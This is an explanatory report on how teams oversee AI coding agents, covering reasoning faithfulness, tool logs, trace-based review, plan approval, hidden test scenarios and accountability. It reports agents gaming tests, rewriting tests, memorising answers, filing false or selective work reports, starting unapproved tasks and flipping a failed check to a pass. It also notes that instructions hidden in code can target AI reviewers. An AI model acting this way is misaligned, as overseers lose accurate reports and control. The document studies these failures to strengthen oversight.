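In the two-session demonstration, the weight on the model's own confidence changed the most. Hedwig therefore relies partly on a model's self-reports, as does the deviation detector in *Beyond the 'Diff'*.

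### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers often test such accounts by planting a hint to the answer in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, now old model. The model sometimes made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

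An agent working on the shop could similarly copy a direct database query from a neighbouring file and then give lower latency as the reason. The reviewer would debate speed, and the bad example would stay in the codebase for the next agent to copy.

Stated reasoning may be more reliable in programming than in these tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can pick a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, but it would probably struggle to plan a change across many files without writing out its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, and cites a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models.

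The best evidence on coding agents is *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 400 runs by four openly available models. In 127 of the 188 failed runs, they traced a defect in the code to a false claim in the agent's reasoning. They then replayed each run and corrected the claim just before the agent submitted its work. The agent fixed the related defect 89% of the time. This suggests that the reasoning often guided the code, but the correction also pointed towards the bug, so the agent might have fixed it whatever the original cause.

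Some of the reasoning would have been very useful to a security reviewer. One agent had to reserve certain tags on a discussion forum for privileged users. It wrote, "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals. The tests did not cover this, but a reviewer who noticed "probably" would have had a good reason to check.

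In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim that led directly to a defect. One agent correctly listed a function among those it had to move to a new file, but then deleted it from the old file without adding it to the new one. A detector that checked only the agent's stated intent would have missed this error.

Such slips seem to be uncommon. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel in which coding agents' actions did not match their stated thoughts in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, though these mismatches were strongly associated with failure. Agents therefore usually do what they have just said they will do, but this does not show whether the reasons they give are the real ones.

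Many reviewers can't see an agent's full reasoning because commercial models typically hide it, which is why Wang and colleagues used openly available ones. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found recorded thinking in only 11.5% of them. The typical entry was 40 characters long, so it was probably a summary. A firm that uses a commercial model may therefore have little reasoning to monitor.

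### What the log of tool calls can establish

The tool log is more trustworthy than the agent's explanation because the software around the model writes it as each call happens. If the log shows that the agent edited the controller, the edit took place, whatever reason the agent gave. This holds only if the agent can't alter the log, so a team should store it out of the agent's reach.

The log can also show what the agent did not do. At the shop, it might show that the agent never opened the architectural specification. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose extracting such facts for reviewers. For each function the agent changed, for example, their summary would show whether the agent searched for other code that uses the function and how many of the results it opened. This would help a reviewer judge whether the agent had considered the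 rest of the system.

Zhuo and Liu (2026) point out in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* that logs alone do not show why the agent chose an action or what evidence it relied on. To learn this, a reviewer still has to go by the agent's own words.

The agent's final message is a poor substitute for the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that it mentioned only about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions are harmless, since reviewers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. False claims are a bigger problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. One agent in the study's wider collection reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although the project had merged the pull request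 more than an hour before the fix existed.

A genuine log can mislead too. Another agent ran a linter but kept only the line of output that showed how many files were checked and that the linter had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The log recorded the command and its output correctly, but the agent had chosen which part of the output to keep.

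Estes and colleagues therefore want summaries to label the agent's reasoning as its own explanation, separate from recorded results. The summaries would also show whether a test belonged to the project or was written by the agent. They would have to leave out passwords and other secrets, which can appear in a trace.

### Traces that are longer than the diff

The runs that Wang and colleagues studied averaged 70 steps and 24,784 tokens of reasoning. That is roughly 18,000 words, or more than an hour of reading, not counting tool output. The faulty patches they replayed changed a median of only 101 lines. Newer models produced more than three times as much reasoning as their predecessors.

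Checking every claim would be a poor use of a reviewer's time. Each run contained an average of 191 checkable claims about the task, and at least 9.6% of all claims were false. But even successful runs nearly all contained false claims, and in failed runs only about one false claim in 26 led directly to a defect.

AI reviewers don't read everything either. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted how many known problems AI reviewers found in 339 agent-written changes. Every reviewer could also inspect the repository.

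| What the AI reviewer used besides the code | Known problems found | Problems behind failed tasks found | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trace | 25.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Messages only, without tool calls | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Questions linked to evidence in the trace | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

Reviewers with the full trace opened only about 10% of it. In the best method, the reviewer first used the trace to write questions, typically eight, each citing a step in the trace and a place in the code. The reviewer then tested the answers.

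In a simpler example from the paper, an agent wrote that a new feature in a data-conversion library would still respect developers' custom conversion rules. The reviewer tested this and found that the feature ignored those rules. The agent's stated reasoning was useful because it gave the reviewer a specific claim to test, and the reviewer did not have to trust it.

These gains may be somewhat inflated. Every trace included the task description, but the reviewers without a trace did not receive it, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the user had asked for. An AI model wrote the list of known problems, and the researchers did not count false alarms. On code by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the fewest known problems, the best method found only 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points more than review without a trace.

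People may not benefit in the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. Participants found the standard trace long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result still gives reason to doubt the graph in *Beyond the 'Diff'*, although that graph would also flag broken rules, which a plain flowchart does not.

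A final interface built around the checklist helped people find errors faster, but overall accuracy barely changed (77%, compared with 73% with the standard trace). People who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of coding agents' traces. The results suggest that it helped people understand a run and locate errors better and faster than the usual terminal log did. But the study used ten multiple-choice questions about the traces, and no one had to decide whether to merge a change.

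Estes and colleagues plan to test that decision. They will give reviewers the diff alone, the raw trace, or a short summary in which every item cites a step in the trace, and measure how often each group approves an incorrect change.

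## Checking plans and evidence in place of reading the code

Traces and diffs show a reviewer what an agent has already done. People can also check the agent's plan before it starts, and afterwards check evidence that the program works, such as test results or a trial run. Some teams use these checks so they can read less of the code, and one team at the security company StrongDM has a rule against people reviewing it at all.

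### Setting the level of oversight before work starts

*SCOPE* (Greiler, 2026) describes a review model in which a team decides, before an agent writes a change, how closely to oversee it. The name stands for Staged Change Oversight with Proportionate Escalation.

At the initial review, the team reads the ticket, the specification or the agent's plan and judges the change's risk and its "alignment need". Risk is the harm the change could do if it went wrong. Alignment need is how much the rest of the team has to know about the change, agree on it or coordinate around it. The team writes its decisions in an oversight record and revisits them at every later stage.

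Up to three more stages follow. In agent review, AI models and fixed checks examine the code, and agents may correct it automatically. In developer review, the developer who directed the agent inspects the work, often with AI help, and judges it. In independent review, other team members challenge the change without repeating the earlier checks. At these stages, people may examine the code, the specification, the plan, the agent's run or the working system.

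The table shows how two changes to the online shop might pass through SCOPE. Both are invented illustrations.

| Stage | Correct a spelling mistake on the checkout page | Let partner companies submit returns and trigger refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | Low risk and low alignment need, so the record asks only for agent review | High risk because outsiders could trigger payments, and high alignment need because the refund and delivery teams will depend on it. The team adds a rule to the plan: partners may return only their own orders |
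| Agent review | An agent confirms that only the text changed | Agents look for bugs and security holes, and a linter checks the dependencies |
| Developer review | Skipped | The developer tries to return another partner's order on a test copy of the shop, then reads the code that checks permissions |
| Independent review | Skipped | A refunds developer asks what happens if a partner's access key leaks |

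If an agent's review showed that the spelling correction had also changed the payment code, the team would update the record and have a person look at the code.

Alignment need is the most useful part of SCOPE for overseeing architecture. A risk score like Meta's would probably miss the shop's growing dependence on one price-formatting helper. Under SCOPE, the team could still send the changes behind it to human reviewers because they affect so many colleagues' code.

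The catalogue's caching shortcut is also easiest to stop at the initial review. An architect who hears the plan can say in one sentence that the query belongs in the data-access layer. But "speed up the catalogue page" sounds routine, and a team might have only an agent review it. The architect would then hear about the shortcut only if that review flagged the new database import.

Greiler's *Why the Traditional Code Review Model Is Under Strain* (August 2026) included only the three later stages of SCOPE, so plan review appears to be a newer addition. Greiler has since tried SCOPE with several development teams, and they identified many changes that seemed to need only two or three stages. No figures have yet been published for time saved or faults missed.

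### What happens when people approve plans

There is more evidence on spec-driven development, in which developers and agents write a specification, a plan and a task list before any code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) scored these documents in 114 open-source projects. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the third of projects with the best documents and 20.4% in the third with the worst. The median number of contributors was also four times as high in the best third, so larger or better-run teams may explain both the better documents and the lower share of bug fixes.

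Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied nine features from their own projects, which included software, books and a research paper. They had to approve each document before Claude Code could start the next one, and an AI reviewer checked each document against a fixed list of defects. Among the 20 documents whose review reports survived, the first review found a defect serious enough to block progress in 15, including every specification and every task list. Common problems were technical claims without proof and subjective criteria for success. If a plan requires only that the catalogue page be "fast", nobody can later check whether the agent succeeded.

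These results suggest that people would often approve flawed plans without help. However, nobody checked how many of the defects were real, and the AI reviewer raised problems in all but 5 of its 111 reports.

Approval also restrained the agent less than it should have. During a book revision, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones, and got an ambiguous reply. It took the reply as consent and added four tasks to a list that Abdo and Brom had already approved. The AI reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent edited them and started work within two minutes.

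Nearly all the controls in this workflow were instructions to the model they were meant to restrain. Approval would have been a stronger control if software had blocked unapproved tasks.

Plans also go out of date. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, who said they compared specifications with code mainly when they completed a change. If later changes alter the design, a reviewer who trusts the old specification will misunderstand the system.

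### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied the operator of a healthcare practice's software, who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have reviewed the code herself. Coding agents built the software, which handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking support, as well as background jobs such as backups and access control. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

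The operator approved or revised the proposed approach before work began. One agent then wrote the code, and another reviewed it in a fresh session. The operator tried the result on a private test copy, and nothing reached the live system until she agreed. She also decided which lessons the agents could save for later sessions. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing live data.

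She therefore exercised control where an agent's output would become permanent or affect real users. For hard decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers. She also had new agents audit wider parts of the system for problems that the usual reviews had missed.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Before relying on a test, the project recreated the failure that the test was supposed to catch and confirmed that the test failed. This is a good habit for any team whose agents write their own tests.

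Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four published sets of security guidance that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items (82%). This is impressive for an operator without training, but it shows only that a check existed for each of those items, not that the checks worked or that the platform was secure.

Several checks did not work. Backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 90 out of 100 checks returned a result and all 90 passed, such a report would show 100%, and nobody would notice the missing ten. In the most serious incident, a monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried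 to repair it, which disrupted the service.

The operator could judge a scheduling page by using it. The clearest failures were in things she couldn't see, such as backups, where she depended on what other software reported. Using a test copy doesn't reveal the architecture either. She approved the proposed approach to each feature but had no direct way to tell whether the code followed it or whether the parts of the platform stayed separate.

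Ferris and Bonilla suggest asking whether a check measures the real outcome, whether it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and whether a wrong result can trigger harmful action. This advice is useful well beyond healthcare. But the study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison, so it can't show that the operator's method produced fewer faults than code review would have.

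### The case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (June 2026) that teams that have a choice should mostly give up code review. A longer draft on his website has the same title and central argument, so the two are versions of one paper. The paper reviews earlier research and presents no new data.

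The argument starts from the premise that agents can do everything reviewers do, at lower cost. Monperrus cites a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, where the best agents solve more than 80% of the tasks, and studies in which AI comments were often as good as those of trained reviewers. But fixing a bug is different from noticing that someone else's fix is wrong, and the Claude models that reviewed fixes for Django accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* (Greiler, 2026) cites a benchmark in which eight models, shown only the diff, found 15% to 31% of the problems that people had raised. Supporting the premise requires comparing how well agents and human reviewers find defects, and the longer draft of Monperrus's paper lists that comparison as a topic for future research.

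Monperrus also argues that human review of agent code provides no real assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests. For this, the paper cites a 2015 article called "Code reviews do not find bugs", which predates coding agents by years. (Greiler was one of its authors, and still wants people to review the changes that need it most.)

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, drawn from 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests by 400 people over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not just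 become more lenient in general.

This fits the idea that people gradually stop looking closely, but the agents also received updates during those months, so their code may have deserved more approvals. Review may have become weaker, but the study doesn't show that it became worthless, since people still approved only 42% of the time in the last tenth of reviews.

The premise that human review can't keep up has the best support. Reviews took longer at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and many changes at the company with the productivity target had no human review. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) adds that the high cost of human feedback limited the value of coding agents at the software company Atlassian. The paper still opposes dropping review altogether, because regulated firms need evidence of human oversight, and it recommends different levels of oversight for different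 code. A long review queue justifies some change, but firms could also hire reviewers, review selectively or write less code.

Monperrus's final premise is that the benefit of code review no longer justifies the effort. Developers at large companies spend a substantial 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, but the paper doesn't estimate the benefit. To compare the two, a firm would need to know how many faults its AI reviewers miss that people would catch, and how much those faults would cost. A single security hole like Moltbook's could do enough damage to justify many routine reviews that found nothing.

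Monperrus reaches a less radical conclusion than the title suggests, and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must answer. This resembles SCOPE with the human stages off by default. A person would step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. This approach works poorly for the shop's unwritten rules, because an agent that hasn't been given a rule has no basis for reporting uncertainty about breaking it.

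Monperrus answers the objection that AI reviewers will miss defects by proposing that several independent agents must agree before a change can merge, although this helps less because models tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text in the code, and Monperrus concedes that no defence fully prevents this.

Monperrus argues that teams should protect a system's architecture through design documents and separate architecture reviews, because reviewers of pull requests mostly comment on surface problems. Bacchelli and Bird's data support this. But a design document doesn't ensure that the code follows it. In the caching scenario, the agent broke a rule that was already in the specification. Monperrus's argument is convincing for rules that a linter enforces on every change, but much less so for other rules.

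### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's AI team has gone further than Monperrus proposes. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) says the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. People write specifications and describe how the software should behave, and agents do the rest. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the three-person team in July 2025. StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, so a mistake could be serious.

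The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents wrote code that only returned "true", which passed narrow tests without doing the job. For example, an access-control function that always grants entry would pass any test that included only permitted users. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test was in the codebase.

The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which describe from start to finish what a user is trying to do. It often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. For the online shop, a scenario might describe a customer who pays for two shirts with a gift voucher, returns one, and expects half the voucher's value back. Simulated users attempt the scenarios, and an AI model judges the results. The team calls its overall measure "satisfaction":

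satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all observed runs

An average like this can hide a serious failure. Suppose the shop has 50 scenarios and runs each one 20 times. If 49 scenarios always succeed and one always fails, satisfaction is 980/1,000, or 98%. That may be acceptable if the failing scenario tests the layout of a receipt, but not if it tests whether a stranger can open someone else's order. McCarthy does not say whether some scenarios must succeed every time.

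StrongDM's product connects to services such as Slack and Jira, which limit how often a program can use them. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how the team avoided these limits by having agents build working imitations of six services from their public documentation. Each imitation had to work with the popular software libraries that programs use to connect to the real service. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

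Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the imitations and the simulated users. He compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which is an expensive but effective way to check software. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the method much less interesting at that price.

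*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that hiding tests matters. Agents built 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The researchers subtracted the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed.

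The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap tended to be wider for larger programs. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning the agents pursued the test score at the expense of what the user wanted, but part of it may come from agents simply failing at a harder task. Either way, a team that saw only the visible results would have overestimated its software.

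StrongDM's scenarios are probably less secret than those tests. Zhao and colleagues used the hidden tests only for scoring, whereas McCarthy says scenarios help drive the agents' work. Each time an agent revises the code after failing a scenario, it may learn something about what the scenarios require. A second set of scenarios that the team used only occasionally would give a more trustworthy result.

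McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores and no figures for bugs or security holes. StrongDM has shown that a small team can build working software this way, but not that the software is as safe as code that people have reviewed.

### Where the evidence can all be wrong together

Scenarios, like plans, cover only what someone thinks to include. More than half of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found broke security rules that users had never mentioned. People who write scenarios about what customers want could easily forget to include an attacker. Moltbook, for example, would have passed a scenario in which two users exchanged messages but failed one in which a stranger queried the message table directly.

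A wrong requirement is even harder to detect than a missing one. Greiler describes a developer who misunderstands a requirement and passes the mistake on to an agent, which writes code to match, tests it against the same mistake, and explains convincingly why everything is correct. A second agent that reviews the work against the same specification will probably agree, because its review rests on the same misunderstanding.

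Greiler recommends looking for reasons the work could be wrong. A developer who asks an agent "Does this handle simultaneous updates correctly?" encourages it to say yes. It is better to ask what the code assumes about simultaneous updates and which sequence of events would break it. Colleagues also help because they may know a constraint that nobody wrote down.

Agents can also interfere with the evidence. In Abdo and Brom's book project, the agent in charge recorded that a check had failed and that work should stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the failure stayed in the log, but the agent carried on with the next tasks. StrongDM's practice of keeping scenarios outside the codebase is a sensible precaution against this, provided the agents can't edit the results either.

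Even honest, well-chosen scenarios reveal little about the code's structure. The agent's shortcut in the shop's catalogue would pass every scenario about browsing. The problem appears later, when the team wants to change the database and finds queries scattered through the controllers. StrongDM might reply that agents can do that work too, and they may well be able to, but the company has published nothing about how its code's structure has changed over time.

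### Who answers for the result

Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, objects to unreviewed code for a different reason. Machines can't be held responsible for what they produce, so people must be, and people can't take responsibility for something they don't understand. Better AI reviewers don't resolve this objection. Ronacher is happy for a machine to review the code first, but expects people who approve large numbers of machine-reviewed changes to rubber-stamp them.

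This doesn't prove that somebody must read every line. Ronacher recalls that when factories replaced individual weavers, responsibility for bad cloth passed to the factory as a whole. A software company can likewise take responsibility for code that no employee has read, by paying for the damage when the code fails. But it also has to find and fix the fault, which requires somebody who understands the system or can learn it quickly.

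The legal position is unsettled. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) notes that software contracts still use the same broad disclaimers as when people wrote and reviewed the code. If StrongDM told a customer that agents had built its product and other agents had tested it, the customer would have no accepted standard for judging whether that was good enough. Insurers have no category for such software either. The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its test results, but says nobody has.

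Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that a person is responsible. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main codebase needed approval from an account other than the author's. Of the next 263 merges, excluding routine bot updates, 71 were approved only by an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

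Some of those approvals relayed a decision Manji had made, and for others, Manji had left the decision to an agent. Nobody recorded which were which. Monperrus proposes giving AI reviewers their own signed identities, which would at least show that an agent had given the approval. The company would still need to record who had allowed the agent to decide.

Bashi AI's two other engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. That is only two people's opinion, but it fits the catalogue example, where the reviewer needs to know a rule that the diff doesn't show.

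### Slowing the inflow

Ronacher's alternative is to let less code in. When changes arrive faster than people can review them, the queue grows until arrivals slow to the rate of review or review speeds up to match. A project that receives 50 pull requests a day and reviews 40 will have 2,500 waiting after 250 days, about as many as the open-source project OpenClaw had when Ronacher wrote. Reviewing 45 a day would only delay that backlog to day 500.

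Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes pauses all contributions. Some good work will be lost this way, but the maintainers have a better chance of understanding what they accept. Ronacher gives no figures on how well this works and admits to not knowing the long-term answer.

Monperrus would probably think this throws away the main benefit of coding agents. That criticism is fair if the extra code is valuable, but the firms in Chen and Stratton's study produced much more code and finished only a little more work. A company can't easily close its own engineers' pull requests unread, but it could limit how many each developer has open at once, so that developers have to finish checking one agent's work before starting another.
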